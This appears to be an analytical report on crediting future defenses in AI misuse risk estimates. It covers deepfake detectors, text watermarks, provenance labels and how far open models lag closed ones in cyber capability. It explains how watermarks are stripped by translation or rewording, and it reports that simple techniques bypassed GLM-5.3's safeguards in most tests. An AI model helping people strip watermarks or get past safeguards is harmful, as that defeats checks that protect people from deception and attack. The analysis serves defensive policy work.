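To see how much this omission matters, Anterola and colleagues assumed that defensive AI cancels 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, email fraud and off-the-shelf malware. These account for $49.65 billion of the total. The remaining $18.25 billion comes from more skilled attackers, ranging from ransomware gangs to states, and they left it unchanged. If *d* is the share that defenders cancel, the total in billions of dollars is:

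Extra harm = 18.25 + (1 − *d*) × 49.65

| Share of common-attack harm canceled | Harm left from common attacks ($bn) | Harm from skilled attackers ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Cut in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.65 | 18.25 | 67.9 | 0% |
| 25% | 37.24 | 18.25 | 55.5 | 18% |
| 50% | 24.83 | 18.25 | 43.1 | 37% |
| 75% | 12.41 | 18.25 | 30.7 | 55% |

Common attacks make up about 73% of the total, so a 75% reduction in them lowers the total by about 55%. If a developer heard that defenders could stop three quarters of AI-assisted phishing and cut its whole estimate by 75%, it would arrive at $17 billion, a little over half the correct figure.

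Anterola and colleagues applied the offsets to common attacks because they believe defensive AI is most mature there. They acknowledge that this is their judgment, not a measurement. The percentages come with no dates, so they are not forecasts, and a developer could not use them as they stand for a detector due next year.

Even generous credit for defenses would not justify wide release on these figures. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a reference point, a figure from a California law that concerns single incidents, whereas their totals are for a whole year. Without any offset, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API would give them to get below $1 billion. With the 75% offset, the limit would rise to about 3.3%, assuming that restrictions reduce every type of harm equally. If defenders canceled all the added harm from common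 attacks, the remaining $18.25 billion would still be far above the reference point.

The dollar amounts are weak estimates. The $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result scales with it, so the original $67.9 billion could be about $14 billion or $136 billion. That range is much wider than the difference between no offset and the largest one. The $500 billion also includes spending on defense, so heavy investment in hardening would raise that year's figure even if it prevented many attacks. The large share of common attacks is also a modeling choice. If common attacks caused only half the harm, a 75% offset would cut the total by 37.5%.

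### Defenses that close one route

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence for a similar total, but their method shows how to count a defense that blocks only one of several routes. An attack needs a series of steps to succeed, so they multiply the chances of success at each step. Some steps can be done in more than one way. An attacker might order DNA, for example, or obtain an existing sample of a pathogen. The step then fails only if every route fails:

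Chance of completing the step = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two routes has a 30% chance of success, so the chance of completing the step is 51%. If better screening of DNA orders cuts the first route's chance of success to 3%, the chance of completing the step falls to about 32%. The screening removes 90% of the risk on the first route but only 37% of the risk at that step. If attackers notice the screening and put more effort into the second route, the defense should get even less credit.

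### A test with fixed targets

Anterola and colleagues want developers to add safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a fixed computing budget and fixed supporting software. They do not base this threshold on the dollar estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, while no model from before 2026 had completed it. Because the simulated network stays the same, a model that meets the threshold would still meet it even if real companies strengthened their defenses.

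The disadvantage is that the simulation will gradually stop resembling well-defended networks. A model could then trigger safeguards for an attack that few companies still need to fear, and its developer would have a fair argument for relaxing those safeguards. The developer would have to make that argument openly, with evidence about the companies' defenses, because the test result would not have changed.

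No regulator can yet enforce a common threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum. A company could therefore write optimistic assumptions about future defenses into its framework's definitions and comply by following them.

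## How promised deepfake detectors and text watermarks turned out

Some earlier promises of better defenses are now old enough to judge. Since 2019, technology companies have announced several tools for recognizing media made with AI: detectors for deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos, images or recordings of people), classifiers and watermarks for AI-written text, and labels inside files that record where a picture came from. These tools can fall short because they don't work well (technical failure), because companies don't use them (non-adoption), or because attackers make fakes with something the tools don't cover (lack of coverage). A developer that counts a future defense when deciding whether to release a model has to consider all three problems, and good laboratory results are not evidence of adoption or coverage.

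### The 2020 deepfake contest

In September 2019, Facebook, Microsoft, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and several universities announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to speed up the development of detectors. Facebook hired more than 3,400 actors, swapped faces in the footage, and gave entrants about 119,000 short clips to train on, 100,000 of them fake. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants competed for $1 million in prizes.

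During the contest, entrants could follow their scores on 4,000 test clips, where the best model was right 82.56% of the time. Facebook then ran the final entries on 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen. The winning model, by the engineer Selim Seferbekov, was right 65.18% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half the clips were fake. Seferbekov's model had ranked fourth on the earlier clips, so the gap between the two top scores doesn't measure how much any one model's accuracy dropped.

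Half of the hidden clips were more of Facebook's own footage, with new actors, and the rest came from the internet. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports separate scores for the two halves, using log loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers "50% likely to be fake" gets 0.69. Seferbekov's model got 0.20 on Facebook's footage but 0.66 on the internet videos, only slightly better than always answering 50%. When it was set to catch nine in ten of the internet fakes, 46% of the clips it flagged were genuine.

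Dolhansky and colleagues were more hopeful, because what models learned from staged clips alone carried over to real ones to some extent. The best models reached an AUC of 0.734 on the internet videos. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Detecting deepfakes is harder on a large platform than in the contest set, because genuine videos vastly outnumber fakes. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest there may be less than one deepfake per million real videos. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos (both rates are invented). It would catch nine of the ten fakes among ten million videos, and flag about 100,000 genuine ones. The platform couldn't delete everything the detector flagged, and its staff would struggle to review it all.

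Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, expected even an imperfect detector to deter less skilled people from posting malicious fakes and to reduce the work of human reviewers (Fortune, 2020). That claim is reasonable for casual users, but it doesn't extend to attackers who can test a fake against the detector before they post it.

### Newer fakes, and why detectors miss them

Four years later, Chandra, Lee and colleagues tested detectors on material that people had actually encountered (*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, 2025). They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Trained analysts then worked out which items were fake.

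Freely available detectors did badly. The audio detector AASIST had an AUC of 1.00 on the older data its makers had used, but 0.43 on the new recordings, which is worse than guessing (0.5). On average, AUC fell by 48% for audio detectors and 45% for image detectors, which would take a near-perfect score close to the level of guessing. For video, the paper reports a fall of 50%, but the scores it lists for three video detectors imply a fall of about 41%.

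Commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues tested the December 2024 versions of 22 of them, and the best were right on 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the analysts relied partly on commercial detectors to label some recordings. No detector reached 90%, the minimum that Chandra and colleagues expected of trained human analysts. The best image detector was right 99% of the time when it flagged an image as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. A journalist could use such a tool to confirm a suspicion, but a bank could not rely on it to stop every forged photograph.

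Detectors miss new fakes because they learn whatever separates the fake examples in their training data from the genuine ones, which might be a faint seam where an older method pasted one face over another. A newer generator that creates the whole picture leaves no seam, so the detector may find nothing wrong. Chandra and colleagues saw this failure with diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. Two video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. After the researchers trained the detectors further on some of the 2024 material, the gap shrank to 5.4%.

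Even after retraining, video detectors were about 35% less accurate when the fake part of a video was an object or a body rather than a face. Background music made retrained audio detectors about 18% less accurate, and people who make deepfakes often add music.

Three papers from 2026 describe the same weakness. *VIGIL* sets out a test with five levels of difficulty, from familiar generators to images from social media, and existing detectors fall further behind at the higher levels. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* reports that scores on standard tests keep rising without a matching improvement on the fakes people encounter, and cites research attributing much of the apparent progress to shortcuts in the test data. In *DF26*, researchers built a new test from the output of current video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, because detectors that do well on older collections often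 fail on unfamiliar generators.

Companies were selling detectors throughout this period, so lack of adoption was not the main problem. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes found a similar gap between test scores and performance in use. It proposes a detector that its operators keep updating, which is a sensible response to new generators, but they can make each update only after somebody has collected examples of the new fakes.

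### OpenAI's text classifier

OpenAI had already published a detector for its model GPT-2 when it released a free tool for recognizing AI-written text on 31 January 2023. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a set of difficult English texts, the tool correctly labeled 26% of the AI-written texts as likely to be AI-written and wrongly gave 9% of the human-written texts the same label.

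Suppose a school ran 1,000 essays through a classifier with these error rates, and students had used AI to write 100 of them. The classifier would flag 26 of those 100 and 81 of the 900 honest essays, so about three quarters of the flagged students would be innocent.

When OpenAI released the classifier, it warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts of under 1,000 characters, worked much worse in languages other than English, and could be fooled by editing. It released the classifier partly to learn whether imperfect tools were useful. On 20 July 2023, it withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy. A developer that had counted on it in January would have lost that defense within six months.

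### How a text watermark works

A classifier has to guess from the style of a finished text. A watermark adds a signal while the model is writing. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability before choosing one. A simple watermark works as follows:

1. Before each choice, the program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into two equal halves. It favors one half. The split changes from token to token and looks random to anyone without the key.
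2. The program slightly raises the probability of every favored token, and the model then chooses. If "big" and "large" would both fit and only "big" is favored, the model becomes more likely to write "big". If only one word makes sense, it will almost always write that word anyway.
3. The detector uses the key to reconstruct each split, and counts how many tokens in the text came from the favored half.
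4. It compares the count with what chance would produce.

In text without the watermark, about half of the tokens will be favored ones by luck. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are favored, its score is:

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

A 200-token text with 130 favored tokens has about 30 more than chance would give. The denominator is about 7.07, so the score is 30/7.07, or 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A detector that flags anything above 4 will catch this text, but it will also flag roughly 30 of every million human texts of the same length. That rate is low, but it would still produce many false flags if a company checked billions of texts.

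The same proportion of favored tokens in a 50-token text would give a score of 2.1, too low to flag. Predictable text is also hard to mark. A model that lists the first 1,000 prime numbers has no freedom to choose favored tokens.

Changing one token usually spoils the evidence for the watermark at two positions, because each split depends on the previous token. The table shows the average effect on the 200-token example if an editor replaces tokens at random.

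| Tokens replaced | Favored tokens expected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 124 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 117 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 108 | 1.1 |

A user who has a different model reword the whole text replaces nearly everything, and the score falls towards zero.

### SynthID and the watermark OpenAI held back

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a subtler method in 2022 while working at OpenAI. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he writes that it was, as far as he knows, the first watermark proposed for large language models, and that Google's SynthID builds on it. The text version of SynthID runs a small tournament for each token. The model draws several candidates according to its own probabilities, a function with a secret key scores them, and the higher scorer in each pair advances until one is left. The detector checks whether a text's tokens have unusually high scores.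 Because all the candidates come from the model's own probabilities, the method can mark text without making any word more likely on average.

OpenAI also had a working text watermark but did not release it. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the tool had been ready for about a year. One person familiar with the tool told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

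OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) explains why the company hesitated over its text watermark. The watermark was highly accurate and survived limited paraphrasing, but users could remove it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking for a special character between all the words and then deleting it. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It put audio and visual content first because it considered them riskier.

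These are good reasons not to expect a watermark to stop people determined to deceive, but weaker reasons to withhold one, since many students and spammers will never bother to reword their text. For those users, the problem with OpenAI's watermark from 2023 to 2026 was that OpenAI didn't use it.

Other companies adopted text watermarks before OpenAI did. Information Age reported that by August 2026 Google was already using SynthID to mark most of its AI-generated text. That month Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models' text, and Aaronson describes this watermark as based on SynthID. Anthropic says it has no practical effect on the quality of Claude's writing and can't identify the user. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide to models released after 2 August and plans to extend it to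 older ones.

OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 with a watermarking system called textGrain. It said it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex by default, but only in the European Union. Customers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on for some of those models.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* reports OpenAI's own test results. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. In another test, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% of the text cut it to 17%. So textGrain works well on long, unedited text, but OpenAI's earlier concern about rewriting still applies.

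OpenAI also limited the detector to approved researchers and expert organizations at first. A teacher who receives a watermarked essay therefore cannot detect the watermark. Restricting access may make the detector harder for attackers to study, but the watermark protects few of the people it could help until more of them can use the detector.

### Labels for images and sound

In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. When OpenAI withdrew its classifier, it said one of these was to develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether "audio or visual content" is AI-generated. OpenAI could hold back its text watermark without breaking this commitment, which didn't cover text.

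OpenAI began attaching provenance metadata to images from its DALL·E 3 model in early 2024. The metadata, stored in the image file, records which tool made the image and how people edited it, in a format set by the industry group C2PA. A cryptographic signature makes the record hard to forge, but anyone can delete it. OpenAI acknowledged this from the start and pointed out that platforms would have to keep the metadata for viewers to benefit.

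Two years later, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) listed the ways a file can lose its record, including uploading, resizing, changing its format and taking a screenshot. In May 2026 OpenAI therefore added Google's SynthID to its images. This watermark is in the pixels and is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI extended it to audio in July and also opened a public tool that checks files for both the record and the watermark. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because somebody may have removed them. InfoQ (2026) describes Google, OpenAI and Meta as converging on the C2PA standard.

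OpenAI has largely done what it promised for its own images. Because it follows the standard, platforms can reliably read its labels, but it can't make them preserve the labels or show them to viewers, so whether viewers benefit depends on other companies. An auditor could test this by uploading labeled files to each social network, downloading them again, and recording how many kept their labels and how many carried a visible notice. OpenAI's announcements don't include such figures.

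OpenAI also had some success with a detector for its own images. In 2024, an early version recognized about 98% of DALL·E 3 images in internal tests and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made with AI. It did far better than the general detectors because OpenAI knew which generator it was looking for. The same detector flagged only 5 to 10% of images from other companies' models, so it would have been little use against someone who chose a different generator.

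### The European marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. Providers already in the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Information Age lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that had agreed to the EU's rules, and notes an exception for very short text.

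The law clearly affected adoption. OpenAI's reasons for holding back a watermark in 2024 were still largely true in October 2026, but by then it had a legal duty with a deadline, and it turned the watermark on by default only where that duty applied. Anthropic also cited the EU requirement, but chose to mark text everywhere.

A separate duty to tell readers about AI-written text is much narrower. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that it generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest. It does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Companies can therefore comply while readers see no notice on most of the AI-written text they encounter.

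### Models that carry no mark

The provider of a hosted model adds the watermark as the model writes. Someone who runs open weights on their own computer controls that step and can leave it out. Christ, Gunn and colleagues point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that existing methods don't work for open models because they depend on keeping the model's parameters secret. The researchers propose putting the watermark into the parameters instead. Developers could use this for future releases, but not to mark copies that people have already downloaded.

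One capable model without a watermark also makes the watermarks on all other models' text easier to remove. A fraudster can write a message with the best hosted model and then have an open model reword it, which removes the watermark and keeps most of the quality. Brookings concluded that watermarking could realistically make evasion harder and identify most content from popular models, but would be of limited use when the stakes are high.

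### Estimating what a similar promise is worth

A developer that hopes to count on watermarks or detectors can estimate their effect by multiplying three shares:

Share of harmful content identified = *C* × *U* × *D*

*C* is the share that comes from tools the defense covers, *U* is the share that reaches somebody who uses a detector, and *D* is the share the detector then recognizes. Lack of coverage lowers *C*, non-adoption lowers *U* (and *C*, if providers don't mark their output), and technical failure lowers *D*.

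Suppose that 60% of casual spam comes from marked models (*C*) and that half of that spam passes through a working detector (*U*). If spammers edit lightly, *D* might be 66%, as in OpenAI's test with synonyms, and the detectors would identify about 20% of all casual spam. Skilled fraudsters would mostly choose unmarked models and edit more, so *C* might be 10% and *D* 17%, and the detectors would identify less than 1% of their text. The values of *C* and *U* are invented, but they show that detectors with a 95% detection rate on untouched text can still miss most misuse in practice. Any credit given to detectors should mainly be for reducing the casual misuse that Schroepfer had in mind.

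When a defense will be deployed needs a separate estimate from whether it works. OpenAI's first text watermark was reportedly ready by about 2023, but the company began marking text in late 2026. A forecaster who expected deployment as soon as the technology worked would have been about three years early, while one who expected it only at a binding deadline would have been nearly right. A prototype therefore deserves much less credit than a defense that a company must deploy by a certain date.

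Software patches are a poor model for watermarks and deepfake detectors. A patch closes a flaw whatever tool the attacker used to find it, and it protects every computer that installs it without the attacker's cooperation. A watermark works only if the attacker's own tool adds it. A detector doesn't need that, but it may have to be retrained for each new generator, and its mistakes harm honest people, as the school example showed. DNA-order screening is closer to ordinary software, since its makers could fix it with an update after researchers found AI-designed sequences that got through.

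Detectors are likely to be weakest just after a new image or video generator is released, before anyone has trained them on its output. The developer can shorten that period by giving detector companies samples in advance. Chandra and colleagues found that retraining improved detectors, which suggests that this would help, at least with fakes that resemble the samples. The developer can then test the retrained detectors on clean, edited and compressed files before releasing the generator.

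## Estimating whether defenders will be ready before attackers catch up

A developer that gives defenders a model early is betting that they will protect their systems before attackers get an equivalent. To judge that bet, the developer has to estimate when a comparable model will exist, when a particular attacker will be able to use one, and when a defense will be in place. Most published figures measure only the gap between models, which is a reasonable place to start but not enough to determine whether anyone will be protected in time.

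### Three dates

Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into hospital networks in January, and an open model gains the same ability in June. A ransomware gang has the open model working by July, and a hospital installs its repaired software in September. The open model is five months behind the closed one and the gang is six months behind, but the hospital needs eight months to install the repair, so the gang can attack it for two months before it is protected.

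When attackers catch up depends on who they are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model's weights, buy access through intermediaries, or distill a hosted model by training a new model on its answers. A less capable criminal has to wait for something cheap and easy to use, and may be unable to run a large model even after its weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips). Smaller models eventually remove this obstacle. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

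A defender is ready only when protection is running, which can be long after somebody finds a flaw or writes a patch. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, organizations have for years taken weeks to months to install patches after their release. Attackers can also learn from a patch before anyone installs it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

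### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organization, measures the gap between open and closed models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. On average, open models were four months behind.

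This test sets a low bar for open models. The researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into one of seven or eight months. It also says that testers who run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies may get degraded versions, which would overstate the gap by making the models look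 weaker than they are.

General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested cyber skills directly. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind.

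The institute also ran longer tests in simulated company networks. One was the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues propose as a threshold, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting as far as Opus 4.5, which is a little under seven months older. From these two kinds of test, AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months.

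AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, and the tests don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. Only eight of the 70 short tasks are at expert level. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated what those models can do.

Price also affects how soon an attacker can use a model. At advertised prices, one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as GLM-5.2 in the 32-step attack, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

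Other measurements use different yardsticks, so the table should not be read as a trend.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber skills, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
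| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

When frontier models are improving quickly, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model 5.5 months behind the frontier could complete tasks less than half as long as the leading models could. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models."

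An average lag also does not show how long a particular advance will stay exclusive. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were well above the earlier trend, and AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a general reason to expect some lag to remain. It argues that the efficiency gains that make a fixed capability cheaper to reproduce also let the biggest investors achieve more with the same money. In the period the paper covers, AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of reaching a fixed level about every six and a half months. An attacker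 who downloads finished weights avoids the training cost, so the lag depends heavily on what other developers choose to publish.

### GLM-5.3 and the length of Mythos Preview's lead

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai also limited access to chosen security partners at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by early September anyone could download the weights.

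On 29 September, Anthropic researchers said that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived." Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They add that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too.

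In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Kumari also reports that on a harder Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had solved. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit after eight hours of work, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

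If GLM-5.3 really matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, Mythos Preview's lead over open models lasted a little over four months if measured to GLM-5.3's launch, or about five if measured to the release of its weights. Epoch AI found a longer lead of six to seven months for the same model, but Epoch's score combines several cyber benchmarks, and a model can catch up on some skills before others.

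Z.ai's own results also vary by task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Defenders with Mythos 5 therefore still had an advantage in exploiting flaws, but not in finding them.

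Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about GLM-5.3 because it sells competing closed models. Its comparison is still useful because it includes the names of the tests and the number of attempts. The case that ordinary criminals had caught up by September is weaker. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by 6 October. Attackers rarely disclose which model they used, so the lack of public reports is only mildly reassuring.

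### Rival companies and unauthorized access

Attackers may not have to wait for open weights. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that in AISI's tests Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in three of ten runs, only one more than GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues give six of ten for Mythos Preview, which suggests a larger lead.

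Researchers disagreed about how close GPT-5.5 was to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that skeptics pointed to the two models' similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and about seven months ahead of the overall trend. GPT-5.5 could therefore replace Mythos Preview for some attacks but not others. A developer has to name the capability it is worried about before it can estimate when attackers will have a substitute.

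A rival's hosted model also has safeguards. OpenAI gave the public a version of GPT-5.5 with stricter limits than the one it gave vetted defenders. So a comparable closed model existed within weeks, but an attacker still had to get around the public version's limits or pose as a defender.

In the spring of 2026, Just Security reported that a group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos itself through one of Anthropic's vendors. The group had this access within weeks of the model's announcement, so it did not have to wait for open models to catch up. Such access does less lasting damage than stolen weights, because Anthropic can cut it off.

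Attackers can be expected to catch up sooner when they have more than one route to a capability. Commey gives each route a yearly rate and adds the rates when the routes are independent. Suppose open models catch up after 5.5 months on average, a rate of about 2.2 a year, and leaks give an attacker access once every two years on average, a rate of 0.5. The combined rate is about 2.7 a year, so the average wait falls to about four and a half months.

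### Commey's formula for a head start

Commey uses such rates to calculate the chance that a defender finishes before attackers have the capability. The defender wins only if it deploys its protection both before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. His formula is:

Chance of success = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*) × *T*))

Here *m* is the defender's deployment rate per year, *s* is the attackers' rate of finding a substitute per year, and *T* is the head start in years. Each rate is one divided by the average time in years, so a defender that needs six months on average has an *m* of 2. exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*.

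The formula assumes that, each day after the selected defenders get the model, there is a fixed small chance that the defender finishes and a fixed small chance that the attackers find a substitute. The chance that neither has happened by the end of the head start is exp(−(*m* + *s*) × *T*), so the part of the formula in the large brackets is the chance that at least one has happened. Because the daily chances never change, the defender is first in a share *m*/(*m* + *s*) of those cases. If *m* is three times *s*, for example, the defender is first in three quarters of them. The chance of success is this share multiplied by the chance in the large brackets.

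A year of early access can provide little protection. In one of Commey's examples, the defender needs two years on average (*m* = 0.5), attackers need three months (*s* = 4), and the head start is one year (*T* = 1). The chance of success is only 0.11, and even an endless head start would raise it no higher than one in nine, because the attackers would usually be first.

The formula also shows when a head start is not worthwhile. Commey proves that if protection is the only benefit of waiting and every month of waiting has some downside, the best head start shrinks towards zero as attackers get faster. His wider comparison of release policies includes other possible benefits of waiting.

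### A software vendor and a plant operator

Suppose defenders get a six-month head start (*T* = 0.5) and attackers need 5.5 months on average to catch up, the middle of AISI's range. A software vendor takes 90 days on average to put a fix into use, and the operator of an industrial plant takes 18 months. These two deployment times are invented. The yearly rates are about 4.06 for the vendor, 0.67 for the operator and 2.18 for the attackers.

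With the same head start, the vendor then has about a 0.62 chance of finishing before attackers catch up, and the operator has about a 0.18 chance.

If the attackers' lag is exactly 5.5 months, the vendor's chance of finishing in time rises to about 0.84, and the operator's rises to 0.26.

The average lag is the same in both calculations, but in the formula the lag varies widely. Attackers have about a one-in-six chance of finding a substitute in the first month and a 42% chance of finding one within three months. Many defenders are not ready when attackers succeed this early. In about a third of cases attackers take more than six months, but the extra time doesn't help defenders because the model goes on general release after six months.

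Which version is more realistic depends on how attackers catch up. A leak can happen on any day, so it is fair to treat it as a constant risk. A rival developer needs months to train a model, so a comparable open model is unlikely to appear in the first week. One way to combine the two versions is to assume that an open model arrives after exactly 5.5 months and that leaks happen at a constant average rate of one every two years.

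The defender's time also matters. The formula gives even the plant operator a small chance of finishing in the first few weeks, but that may be impossible if the operator has to wait for a planned shutdown. If the operator always needs the full 18 months, its chance of success is zero.

| Assumption | Vendor (90 days) | Operator (18 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Both times vary, as in the formula | 0.62 | 0.18 |
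| Attackers' lag is exactly 5.5 months | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Open model after exactly 5.5 months, plus the risk of a leak | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Attackers' lag varies, but the defender's time is exact | 0.58 | 0 |

In every row, the vendor has a better-than-even chance of being ready in time, while the operator has at most about a one-in-four chance. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but under all of them the operator is the defender the developer should worry about.

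### Whether to improve the lag estimate or the deployment time

Whether open models are four months behind or seven makes little difference in this example, although much of the debate about them is over that question. The next table uses the original formula with a six-month head start.

| Attackers' average lag | Vendor | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 months | 0.56 | 0.15 |
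| 5.5 months | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 7 months | 0.66 | 0.19 |

Defenders' chances of being ready in time fall sharply only when the lag is much shorter, such as when a rival's model or a leak gives attackers the capability within weeks. Before choosing between four months and seven, a developer should check whether some attackers already have a faster way to get the capability.

A longer head start doesn't help much either. If attackers lag by an average of 5.5 months, doubling the head start to a year raises the vendor's chance from 0.62 to 0.65 and the operator's from 0.18 to 0.22, because attackers will probably have a substitute before most of the added time begins. Halving the operator's deployment time to nine months would raise its chance to 0.31 with no extra delay. A developer with a limited budget will often do more good by paying for engineers and testing at slow organizations than by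 holding the model back longer.

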